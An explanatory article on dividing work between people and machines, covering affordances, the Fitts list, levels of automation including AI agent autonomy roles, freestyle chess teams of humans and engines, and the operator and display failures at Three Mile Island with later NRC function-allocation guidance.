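# Dividing work between people and machines: interfaces, roles and process

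## What affordances and function allocation are

Function allocation is deciding which parts of a job people do, which parts machines do, and which parts they share. A function is a piece of work that a system must get done, such as detecting a fault or choosing a response, whether a person or a machine does it. Psychologists and engineers have studied function allocation since the mid-twentieth century, first for air traffic control, later for power stations and cockpits, and now for AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that carry out tasks with software tools. The field also covers the design of the displays, controls, questions and permissions through which people and machines interact.

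At a supermarket self-checkout, the shopper scans the barcode on each item, and the machine looks up the price, adds up the bill and takes the payment. An attendant looks after several machines at once, approves sales of alcohol and fixes problems. Loose apples often have no barcode for the machine to read, so the function of identifying them falls to the shopper, who picks them out from pictures on the screen. If a queue builds up, the cause may be a rule that freezes the machine until the attendant arrives, even when the shoppers and scanners are quick enough. Rules of that kind belong to the process, which is the order of steps, checks and handovers by which people and machines produce a result. A handover is the moment when a function passes from one to the other. The process can matter more than how capable the people or the machines are, a claim that the former world chess champion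 Garry Kasparov put into a formula.

### Affordances and signifiers

The American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the word affordance. *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, defines the affordances of an environment as what it offers an animal, for good or ill. A surface that is level, flat, rigid and large enough affords support, but those properties have to be measured relative to the animal, since the surface of a pond will support a water bug but not a horse. A ledge at an adult's knee height is a seat for the adult but not for a small child. A hand can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one. An affordance is therefore a relation between a thing and a user, and one cannot identify it by examining the thing alone.

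Gibson's affordances exist whether or not anyone notices them, but designers care a good deal about whether people do. Don Norman, who brought the term into design in 1988, at first used it for the visible clue to an object's use, such as a flat plate showing that a door should be pushed, as Baber recounts in *Designing Smart Objects to Support Affording Situations* (2018). Norman later conceded in *Affordances and Design* that he should have written "perceived affordance". He pointed out that every computer screen affords touching, but only some screens detect the touch.

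In *Signifiers, not affordances*, a 2008 column for ACM Interactions, Norman told designers to forget affordances and provide signifiers. By a signifier he meant any perceivable cue that carries meaning, whether or not somebody put it there on purpose. A passenger who finds a railway platform crowded knows that the train has not come yet, while an empty platform suggests that it has left. Someone reading a printed book can see how much remains from the thickness of the unread pages, but an e-reader gives no such cue unless its designer adds one.

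An affordance is an action that an object or system makes possible for a particular user. A signifier is a perceivable sign of which action is possible or what state the system is in. Either can occur without the other. For example, a sticker that looks like a button suggests an action that is not possible, and an unmarked gesture on a phone may do something useful that few owners find.

Since an affordance is a relation, the user need not be a person. This extends Gibson, who wrote about animals, but Norman's paraphrase in the ACM Interactions column leaves room for it by referring to actions possible for "a specific agent". A barcode affords identification to a scanner but almost nothing to a shopper. Programmers routinely design for machine users. The Amee Project's *Forget affordances, provide signifiers* is about programs that request data from a web server. The server's reply can contain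 links and forms that list the next available steps, with the address and expected details for each, and a program that recognises the forms can act on them. Somebody therefore has to decide both what a machine shows to people and what people provide to the machine, such as labels, documented commands and permissions.

### The Fitts list

In March 1951 ten American psychologists delivered a research plan to the government board that was developing a new air traffic control system. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) asked what role, if any, people should have in such a system. They sketched four possibilities: full automation, automation with people monitoring it, a largely automatic system in which people perform certain critical functions, and human control with much better displays and computers. To help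 choose among these, they compared people with the machines of the day in eleven statements, six favouring people and five favouring machines.

Some of the statements split a single ability between people and machines. In memory, people were better at storing large amounts of information for years and recalling the relevant fact at the right time, while machines were better at holding something briefly and then erasing it completely. In reasoning, people were better at induction (drawing a general rule from many cases) and machines at deduction, including calculation. People could improvise, and machines could repeat a routine task without getting bored. A human eye could detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. But when experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots, the pilots took about a second and a half after seeing their instruments to begin levelling the aircraft,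 and an autopilot would have responded much sooner.

Later writers named the eleven statements the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Read literally, the list implies that each function should go to whichever side performs it better, but Fitts and colleagues claimed less. They described some of their statements as little better than informed opinion and said that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build. They also named considerations that the comparison leaves out, including cost, training and how many years a person can keep doing the job.

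Fitts and colleagues were also wary of the monitoring role that the rule readily produces, in which a person watches a machine and steps in when it fails. They thought this was one of the worst kinds of work for keeping somebody alert. An alarm would not be enough, because a controller who takes over in an emergency has to understand the traffic at that moment and just before it. They also expected skills to fade, since a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may become worse at flying by hand. They proposed having machines monitor people instead, for example with equipment that makes it impossible to assign two aircraft to the same block of airspace. Railways had long worked this way, with people moving the traffic and automatic equipment guarding against collisions. Fitts and colleagues did report evidence on the other side, since people were already monitoring electrical substations,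 and they asked for surveys of power plants and military lookout posts to settle the matter.

### The substitution myth

Half a century later, Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected the whole method of comparison in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (2002). They argued that automation transforms people's work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a tally of who does what misses the main effect. Critics use the term "substitution myth" for the opposite belief, that a machine can take over a function from a person and leave the rest of the work as it was. The self-checkout fits Dekker and Woods's description quite well. It moved the scanning from the cashier to the customer, and it also created the attendant's job, which consists almost entirely of handling exceptions at several tills at once.

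Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how people and machines can get along together. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) made that question more specific in *How to make automated systems team players*. They argued that users need to see what an automated system is doing and will do next (observability), and to be able to redirect it fluently when they see a reason to step in (directability). In design terms, observability depends on signifiers and directability on affordances.

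Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou have defended the list as a scientific theory about which functions engineers automate. Judged that way, they found it plausible, simple and broadly accurate. Engineers mostly do automate what machines do better, because performance is the main reason to automate anything. They complained that theories of human-machine teamwork give designers no explicit answer about whether to automate a particular function. They also pointed out that Fitts and his colleagues had anticipated skill loss and poor monitoring in 1951, decades before their critics. But they noted that Fitts himself, in 1962, called the attempt to make a list trivial and somewhat misleading.

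Much of this dispute comes from treating two questions as one. The list may predict fairly well which functions a designer will give to a machine without predicting what the remaining job will be like. Its entries also go out of date. De Winter and Dodou themselves wrote that computers could already outperform people at chess, face recognition and lip-reading in some conditions, so any allocation based on the human column needs revisiting as machines improve.

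Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) continued the quarrel in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, writing that people have always compared humans with machines on the machine's terms, rarely to the humans' advantage, and tracing this outlook to Fitts. Part of their evidence is wrong. They quote, as Fitts's own, a complaint that engineers have perfected tools and hardly attempted to improve the worker. The sentence comes from a nineteenth-century mechanics textbook, and the psychologist Morris Viteles quoted it in the foreword to the 1951 study to illustrate a view that his field was abandoning. He said the field was replacing it with the principle that "machines should be made for men; not men forcibly adapted to machines."

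### Levels, stages and the user's role

A person and a machine can share a function. The level of automation is how much of the function the machine performs without a person, from none to all. The best-known scale has ten levels. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew it up in 1978 for the remote control of undersea vehicles. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first and reports afterwards, always at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when its program selects something to report at level 9. At level 10 it acts without involving the person.

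A single level of automation is a crude description of a system that does several kinds of work, so in 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens distinguished four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can have its own level. The self-checkout is close to the top of the scale in reading barcodes and adding up prices, but close to the bottom in deciding whether a customer is old enough to buy wine. A designer can automate the gathering and analysis heavily and leave the decision to a person. Researchers have tested the effects of such choices in studies of nuclear control rooms.

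Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett, aerospace engineers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objected that all such scales describe the machine and leave the reader to infer the person's job. A warning system that only suggests an action sits low on the scale, but a pilot who is too busy to judge the suggestion will obey it. A highly automated system may have a user who overrides it all day.

The scale is still in use. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) matches five new autonomy levels for software teams to ranges on the 1978 scale. For AI agents, however, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists other ways of ranking autonomy, by the agent's performance on tasks, the agent's role, or the user's role. Ranking by the user's role partly answers the objection that the person is missing. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang,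 2025) defines five levels by what is left for the user to do. It illustrates them with one agent and one request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| User's role | How the work proceeds | What control the user has |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans, searches and reads; the agent offers search terms, summaries and code | The agent acts only on request or after approval |
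| Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks | The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for the user's preferences and expertise | The user can comment, pause and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off | The user approves or rejects |
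| Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | The user can read a log and press an emergency off-switch |

The model, its tools and the computer it works on stay the same in all five rows. The scheme's main point is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, so a designer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. The user may also be another AI agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for grading the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the five roles and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels.

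A person's assigned role may differ from their role in practice. Feng and colleagues worried that approvers lose interest and approve requests with little scrutiny. That would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it missed, without enough checking. For example, they judged an agent that can earn money if a user gives one simple approval to be about as risky as an agent that needs no approval.

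The user may also have had no say in the design. Authority is the power to decide or act, responsibility is being answerable for the result, and automation can separate them. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they used. The clinicians took advice from their systems and made the final decision. For the five finance workers, software approved or refused the loans, and they had to explain the outcome to the customers. Sixteen interviews cannot establish how common this is, but they show that "the user's role" can mean answering for decisions that a machine made.

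### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why a job made up of leftover tasks tends to be a bad one. She described designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and automate everything they can, leaving the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are usually hard, and nobody chose them because they suit a person or belong together. In an industrial plant, they consist mainly of watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

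Taking over manual control requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, whereas a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long time only watching, the experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner. Operators' knowledge of the plant also suffers, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by controlling it. Bainbridge noted a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not acquire.

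The operator also lacks knowledge of the process's current state. Someone who controls a process by hand has a mental picture of what it is doing and what it will do next, which takes time to form. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in at once doesn't have that time, and also needs more than ordinary skill because something has already gone wrong.

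Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge, like Fitts and colleagues before her, cited Norman Mackworth, whose laboratory studies found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers may make operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. The deeper difficulty is that engineers may have installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer an impossible task, because the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

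She suggests that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on simulators. She also argues that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is too late to recover the process. The most successful systems, where people rarely need to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

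Bainbridge bases her argument on other people's studies, not an experiment, and some of those studies favour automation. In one comparison, people did better by hand when they controlled a single thing, but better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. She challenges the assumption that the tasks left to people will be easy more than she challenges the decision to automate.

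### When an allocation is correct

If comparing abilities is not enough to determine whether work is "correctly assigned", another standard is needed. Feigh and Pritchett (2014) set out five requirements that any allocation should meet, rather than looking for a single best one. These are minimum conditions, so a system could meet them all and still fall short of complementarity, where a person and a machine together do better than either would alone.

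1. Each agent, human or machine, must be able to perform each function it receives. This is the Fitts comparison, with a harder test for the human side, because a person who is responsible for a machine's results has in effect received the function of judging them. Someone without the means to judge will tend to trust the machine too much or too little, and afterwards others will call it human error.

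2. Each agent must be able to perform its whole set of functions together, in realistic conditions. Automation usually lowers the average workload, but it can raise the peaks. When an air traffic controller changes a flight's route, the crew may have to reprogram the flight computer, answer the controller and find new charts all at the same time. A set of leftovers is also harder to manage than a set of tasks that draw on the same information.

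3. The teamwork must be feasible. Every division of work creates further work, since the parties have to pass information, wait for each other and check. Machines are often clumsy at this. A human colleague can usually sense when an interruption would be unwelcome, and most automation has had no way of telling.

4. The allocation must fit work that changes from moment to moment. Suppose a pilot controls the aircraft's pitch by hand while an automatic throttle controls its speed. On paper that is a clean division, but pitch and speed affect each other, so a change by the throttle obliges the pilot to correct. Faults of this kind may appear only in simulation or in service. People also need room to change their approach when something unexpected happens, because automation tends to fail outside the conditions for which its designers built it.

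5. Somebody must have chosen the allocation deliberately, and early, before engineers build the technology and its displays. By the time people can try out a finished system, a change in who does what may mean rebuilding it. Organisations then often keep the flawed division of work and try to make up for it with procedures and training.

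## How two amateurs with computers beat grandmasters at freestyle chess

In freestyle chess, a team may combine any number of people and computers and use any kind of help, so the players decide which functions to give to people and which to machines. The game suits the study of function allocation because every contest has a clear result and ratings measure how strong each person or chess engine (a program that analyses positions and picks moves) is alone. The usual rating is the Elo scale, on which a grandmaster typically has 2500 or more. Under its formula, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent should score about three points in a thousand games.

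The format grew out of an experiment by Kasparov, who had lost a match to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, each using a PC. In a 2010 essay for the New York Review of Books, Kasparov recalled that the computers caught tactical blunders and left the players free to think about strategy. The computers also took away his advantage over Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, and the two drew 3–3.

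### The 2005 tournament

The first PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament began in May 2005 on Playchess, a website run by the German company ChessBase. According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005), about 50 teams from twenty countries entered the qualifier, and nine went through to the main event, where grandmasters and leading computer teams joined them. Each side had 60 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move. Eight teams then played knock-out matches for a first prize of $10,000.

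The most powerful hardware did badly. The chess supercomputer Hydra entered in 16- and 32-processor versions, and neither reached the quarter-finals. Dieb Fritz, a four-processor server playing without human intervention, got that far but lost heavily to a grandmaster using a weaker machine. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. On 15 June ChessBase tentatively concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player on the planet.

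Four days later a team with no titled players won the tournament. ZackS had already finished a full point ahead of the field in both the qualifier (6 out of 7) and the main event (6.5 out of 8). Spectators assumed that grandmasters were behind the team, and some guessed Kasparov. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the players as Steven Cramton, rated 1685, and Zackary Stephen, rated 1398, both from New Hampshire. They used three ordinary computers and four chess engines: Fritz, Shredder, Junior and Chess Tiger. In the final they beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had computers and a colleague rated above 2600, by 2.5 to 1.5.

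### How ZackS chose a move

Cramton and Stephen explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They did much of the work before the games, picking openings from their own repertoires, checking them against a database of past games, and trying out ideas in practice games between engines.

During a game they drew up a short list of candidate moves, usually three or fewer. Some came from their experience of similar positions, and others were moves the engines agreed on. They split the list, and each explored different lines on the computers. When one found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations, mainly Shredder's and Fritz's. They had studied how each engine evaluated particular types of position, which gave them some basis for choosing when the engines disagreed. They also tried to overcome the horizon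 effect, in which an engine misjudges a position because the decisive events lie just beyond its search depth.

| Function | What the people did | What the machines did |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing openings | Chose the lines and predicted the opponent's replies | Supplied past games and played practice games |
| Finding candidate moves | Proposed moves from experience | Proposed moves from search |
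| Calculating what follows | Chose which lines to explore | Calculated the lines |
| Evaluating the results | Weighed one engine against another | Gave each position a score |
| Deciding | Chose the move and when to stop analysing | Nothing |

This is about level 3 or 4 on the ten-level scale of automation. The engines were directable, in Christoffersen and Woods's sense, because the players could have them analyze any line they chose.

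The third game of the final shows the division of work in practice. After two draws, Dobrov had an answer to ZackS's usual line against his opening, so ZackS switched to a backup line that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games. They chose a move order that they expected Dobrov to answer from habit. He played his first few moves at once but then began to spend two or three minutes on each move, so they concluded that he was not fully prepared. Only the people could interpret his use of the clock, because the engines analysed only the board. On move 16 Stephen played a pawn advance that he had found in a correspondence game some months earlier.

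On move 23 almost every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first. The pair played a queen move instead, to make Dobrov put his queen on a worse square. A few moves later Fritz rated Dobrov's position as slightly better, but they continued with their plan and won the game. A draw in the fourth game settled the match. The win does not prove the queen move was better than the pawn move, and Stephen admitted that some of the plan's benefits became clear only in hindsight.

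The method was slow. In a quarter-final game they could not work out in time how to handle a possible knight sacrifice, and came close to losing. In the next game they had the advantage, argued about how to continue, and lost it.

### Kasparov's formula

In the 2010 essay, Kasparov attributed the win to the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions. He concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to "strong human + machine + inferior process".

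This is a fair summary of one tournament but weak evidence for a general rule. ZackS won the final with one win and three draws. Luck does not explain the whole run well, since ZackS scored 12.5 out of 15 before the knock-out rounds, although seven of those games were against a field without titled players. The larger problem is that nobody recorded how Dobrov's team worked, so the label "inferior process" is based on the team's loss. There was also no control group, because nobody asked the grandmasters to try ZackS's routine or ZackS to play without it.

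The term "weak human" is also misleading. Cramton and Stephen were weak at chess without a computer, but they were expert at running engines and had prepared their openings more thoroughly than one would expect from their ratings. Part of what Kasparov called process was therefore human skill that chess ratings do not measure.

Later data support that reading. In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) followed 112 players through three kinds of tournament between 2000 and 2017: ordinary chess, "centaur" chess (in which a person consults an engine during the game) and engine chess (in which the person only selects and tunes the engine beforehand). In ordinary games, a player rated about 183 points higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. That link almost disappeared in 905 centaur games. Players' past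 results with engines predicted performance instead, and skill with engines was unrelated, or even negatively related, to skill at ordinary chess.

So a weak chess player can be a strong partner for an engine. But Krakowski and colleagues measured skill at working with engines by earlier results, so their study shows that some people keep doing well with engines, but not what they do differently. It supports the first half of Kasparov's formula better than the second because it did not compare processes.

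### Freestyle teams against engines alone

Kasparov's claim about strong computers is easier to check, because the moves of hundreds of teams and engines survive. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan of the University at Buffalo compared 850 performances from the eight PAL/CSS tournaments of 2005 to 2008 with a nearly equal number by engines playing alone in the same years. He judged every move with Stockfish 4, an engine from 2013. An earlier version had used the engine Rybka, which could have biased the result in favour of the freestyle teams because many of them had used it too.

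How freestyle teams compared with engines depended on the measure. The teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100 when ranked by how often their moves matched Stockfish's first choice. They did slightly worse than the engines when ranked by the average size of their errors. Regan traced this to one set of engine matches with exceptionally low error. Those matches allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, more time than the freestyle teams had, so the comparison was somewhat unfair to the teams.

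The study therefore supports only the claim that people with engines played at least about as well as engines alone in those years and, on one measure, clearly better. It does not show which part of the teams' work made the difference. The economist Tyler Cowen, a childhood friend of Regan's, drew larger conclusions. According to *How to Catch a Chess Cheater*, a profile of Regan, Cowen built a chapter of his 2013 book *Average Is Over* on this research and predicted an economy of high-performing teams of people and computers.

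### What happened as the engines improved

In *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), on the blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen recalled that the person's main job had been to decide which program to follow when two disagreed. This was the work that had set ZackS apart. Engines then became so strong that choosing between them was no longer worthwhile. The choice mattered again when engines with very different designs appeared, but by then a program could make it. Researchers combined up to ten versions of DeepMind's AlphaZero, each trained for a different strategy, and the combination played better than AlphaZero alone.

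Correspondence chess, in which players have days for a move and may use engines, shows the same decline over a longer period. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards (2023) described how he used to win by doing better research than his opponents. In one game he reached a position for which a well-known opening book gave only one continuation. The engines of the time also favoured that continuation because it won a pawn, but it led to a certain draw. Edwards found another move that led to a winnable endgame, too far ahead for the engines to evaluate. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a new move he had prepared before play started.

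Engines that evaluate positions with neural networks removed most of these chances. Edwards won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In another game of that final, he manoeuvred for 37 moves to make his opponent advance a single pawn, but only drew. Strong events now regularly finish without anyone winning a game. These draws don't rule out that a person can still improve on the engine's play, but any such improvement is now too small to affect the results.

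Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, separate two quantities that are easy to confuse here. Let P(H) be a person's performance, P(A) the machine's, and P(H+A) that of the two together:

- Augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)
- Synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Augmentation is positive whenever the machine helps the person, while synergy measures how well the two complement each other. An amateur who copies a modern engine's moves gets a lot of augmentation but no synergy, because the amateur adds nothing to the engine's play.

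Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that the range of work to which people can add something changes as machines improve. Once the engine is far stronger, a person who overrides it has few chances to improve its move and many to make it worse. They call this kind of intervention an "asymmetric error channel". The person can avoid the harm by always accepting the engine's move, but then contributes nothing to the choice. Ciancarini and Pareschi expect people to remain useful in other ways, such as setting objectives, choosing tools and dealing with exceptions. Their argument is an interpretation of the chess record and includes no new experiment.

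A simulation in *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) shows how the gain disappears. It paired Maia, a program trained to imitate human players rated about 1900, with Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. When the two proposed different moves, a "manager" program chose between them. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, scoring 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw.

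When the partners were about equally strong, Maia alone averaged 0.40 and Leela alone 0.35. With a strong chess engine as manager, the team scored 0.48. Letting that manager search much deeper raised the score only to about 0.50, although it could have scored 0.94 by playing its own moves. A manager trained only on the results of the team's games did better, at 0.54, even though it saw only the position and not the two proposed moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that an expert manager picks moves that would be good if an expert played the rest of the game, and doesn't allow for the mistakes its weaker partners will make later. Knowing the partners helped a manager more than being better at chess, which fits ZackS's account. The trained manager still seemed to need some chess knowledge, since it had learned to give more weight to pieces under attack.

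Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia the same and replaced Leela with stronger and stronger versions. Both managers still beat Leela alone with the first stronger version, but neither did with the next two. An "oracle" manager, which could simulate both partners and the opponent, found large gains even in the most unequal team. No real player can see an opponent's future replies, so this result shows only that the weaker partner still offered some useful moves. These had become rare, and the managers could not identify them. Timing also matters when a stronger engine helps a weaker one. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) found that one well-timed move from a much stronger engine helped a weak one more than five at random moments. No people took part in either simulation, and a real team can discuss a position instead of just picking one of two moves.

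Kasparov's view also shifted. After AlphaZero beat Stockfish, winning 28 games and losing none, he wrote that machines could be "the experts, not merely expert tools". He still wanted people and machines to work together, because a machine will sometimes miss an exception to its rules.

How long a process advantage lasts therefore depends on how quickly the machine improves and how much time people have to find its mistakes. In games of an hour or two, the good evidence for human-engine teams covers only 2005 to 2008. With days for each move, Edwards was still winning through research in 2017, twenty years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but within a few years that advantage had almost gone. ZackS's knowledge went out of date especially quickly because much of it concerned the faults of particular versions of Fritz and Shredder. Such a team has to compare itself with the machine alone each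 time a new version appears, and change its division of work when the people no longer improve the result.

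## Nuclear control rooms after Three Mile Island

ZackS could change its division of work between games, but the operators of a nuclear power station inherit one that designers and regulators settled years earlier. In an emergency, they may have only minutes to make it work. Four men were in that position on 28 March 1979, when the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, TMI-2, began losing its cooling water. The accident wrecked the core but did little harm outside the plant, since the people living within 50 miles together received less than 1 per cent of the radiation they get from natural sources in a year. Function allocation later became part of the US licensing review for reactors.

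### A light that showed the command

TMI-2 kept the water around its core under such high pressure that it could not boil. This water heated a second loop of water, which turned to steam and drove the turbine. A tank partly filled with steam, called the pressurizer, held the pressure steady. A relief valve on top opened if the pressure rose too high.

Shortly after 4 a.m. the pumps feeding the second loop stopped. The turbine shut down within two seconds, the reactor's water grew hotter and expanded, and the relief valve opened. Eight seconds into the accident the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. These responses were automatic, as the designers intended. But radioactive decay went on producing about 6 per cent as much heat as before, so the core still needed water. After 13 seconds the pressure had fallen enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open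 for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

The control panel had a light for this valve, but it showed only that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off, which amounted to a command to close. The light accurately signified the command, but the operators read it as a signifier of the valve's position, an easy mistake when the two nearly always agree. A correct signifier would have used a sensor on the valve itself to show that it was open, and comparing that reading with the command to close would have identified the fault. The operators could have stopped the leak at any time by closing a second valve in the same pipe, the block valve, but the light led them to think they had no need to.

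Other instruments did indicate the leak. One emergency procedure listed a temperature of 200°F in the drain pipe below the relief valve as the sign of an open valve, and the temperature that morning reached 285°F. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, so the operators were used to readings near 200. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, attributed the rest to heat left over from the valve's brief opening, which was a sensible explanation for anyone who believed the valve had closed.

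### Why the operators cut the cooling water

Two minutes into the accident, the pressure had fallen so far that emergency pumps started automatically and poured about 1,000 gallons a minute into the reactor. About two and a half minutes later, Edward Frederick, one of the two control room operators, shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

Frederick was watching the water level rise in the pressurizer. Operators treated that level as a measure of how much water the whole system held. Their instructors had also taught them never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without its cushion of steam the pressure becomes hard to control. The level is a good guide in normal operation, but that morning water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam bubbles pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level rose while the core was losing its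 cooling. The clue was a high level together with low pressure, a combination that George Kunder, a technical superintendent who arrived at about 4:45, had never seen.

The alarms made it harder to put readings together. More than 100 went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," the other operator, Craig Faust, said later. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, several instruments ran off their scales, and the printer that listed the alarms fell more than two hours behind. Lit alarms had lost much of their meaning well before that morning. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission, which investigated the accident, that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. A maintenance tag also covered one of two lights showing that valves on the backup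 water supply to the steam generators were closed. Faust found and opened those valves after eight minutes. The delay made no real difference to the damage, but it distracted the crew from the leak.

Somebody finally closed the block valve at 6:22, but the reason is unclear. A representative of the reactor's supplier had asked about the valve by telephone. Frederick once credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, and another time testified that the crew could think of nothing else to try.

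At Three Mile Island, the automatic system correctly started the emergency pumps, but the operators overrode it. If they had left the pumps running, the core would have survived even with the relief valve stuck open. The President's Commission therefore called inappropriate operator action the major factor. It also blamed poor training, unclear procedures, the design of the control room and the failure of organisations to learn from earlier incidents, and concluded that such an accident was "eventually inevitable".

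The best evidence for this wider view is an incident 18 months earlier at another plant, Davis-Besse. There too, a relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency water. Nothing serious followed, because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent power and the operators shut the block valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the supplier of both reactors, warned in an internal memo that at full power the water might well have fallen too low to cover the core. An official at the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and an engineer at another utility raised similar concerns. Nobody passed the lesson on to the companies running the plants. Two crews made the same mistake from the same readings, which suggests the cause lay mainly in the displays and training they had in common.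 In Christoffersen and Woods's terms, the automation was easy to direct but hard to observe, and the operators redirected it wrongly.

### How allocation became part of licensing

A 1983 NRC report set out one of the first methods for allocating functions in nuclear plants. Later guidance built on it, according to *Addressing Function Allocation for the Digital Transformation*. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, 1994) made allocation one element of a review of the applicant's whole design process. The NRC reviewed the process as well as the finished control room because the first applications for new reactor designs arrived without detailed designs, and because experience showed that many human-factors problems begin early.

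In the third revision of NUREG-0711, the NRC expects applicants to begin with what went wrong at earlier plants. They then list the plant's functions, from broad goals such as safety down to single pieces of equipment, and state what each function requires. For each one the designers choose a level of automation:

- manual control
- shared operation, in which the machine does some parts and people do others
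- operation by consent, in which the machine takes over when a person tells it to
- operation by exception, in which the machine works alone except in situations defined beforehand
- fully automatic operation

The designers must document a technical reason for each choice. A need for very fast responses, constant repetition or precise control favours the machine. A need for judgement favours people, as does a need to keep operators involved in case they have to perform the function themselves. This last criterion reflects part of Bainbridge's argument.

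The designers also have to count monitoring the automation, and taking over from it, as part of the crew's work. They add up all the duties they have given to people and check that these do not interfere with one another. They then analyze each task to determine what alarms, information and controls it needs, how long it takes and how many people it requires. The results shape the displays, procedures, training and staffing. Finally, operators test the whole system in a simulator, and the team tracks any problem until it is resolved.

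### Keeping water in the reactor, step by step

An example of a safety function in NUREG-0711 is controlling the amount of water in the reactor's cooling system. A design team for a plant like TMI-2 might work through it as follows.

1. The team reviews earlier plants. It records that at Davis-Besse and TMI-2 a relief valve stuck open and operators then cut the emergency water because the pressurizer level was rising.

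2. It breaks the function into pieces small enough to assign: starting the emergency pumps, isolating a leaking relief valve, and stopping the pumps.

3. It specifies how anyone would know that emergency water is needed, available, flowing, doing its job and safe to stop. The purpose is to keep the core covered. The sign of success therefore has to be something like the water level in the reactor itself, or how far the water is from boiling. The pressurizer level fails this test, so this step would have exposed the rule of thumb that misled Frederick.

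4. It assigns each piece. Starting the pumps goes to the machine, because the pressure can collapse within two minutes, while the crew is busy with alarms. Isolating the relief valve is a closer call. A machine could close the block valve whenever a sensor shows the relief valve open at low pressure. But in some emergencies operators open the relief valve on purpose, to let hot water out while pumps push cold water in, and an automatic closure would defeat them. Operation by consent is a reasonable compromise: the system points out that the valve has not obeyed its command, and closes the block valve when an operator agrees. Stopping the pumps goes to people, who have to judge whether the leak is really over.

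5. It writes down these reasons and adds the new monitoring duties to the crew's total. Somebody has to check that the pumps have started, and start them by hand if they have not.

6. It works out what the crew needs to see: the actual positions of both valves, the flow from the pumps, and the temperature and pressure of the reactor water, preferably side by side. It then compares the time needed to notice and stop the leak with the time before the core is uncovered.

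7. Operating crews run the accident in a simulator, with the failed pumps and the full flood of alarms. If some of them stop the emergency water too early, the team changes the display, the procedure or the allocation and tests again.

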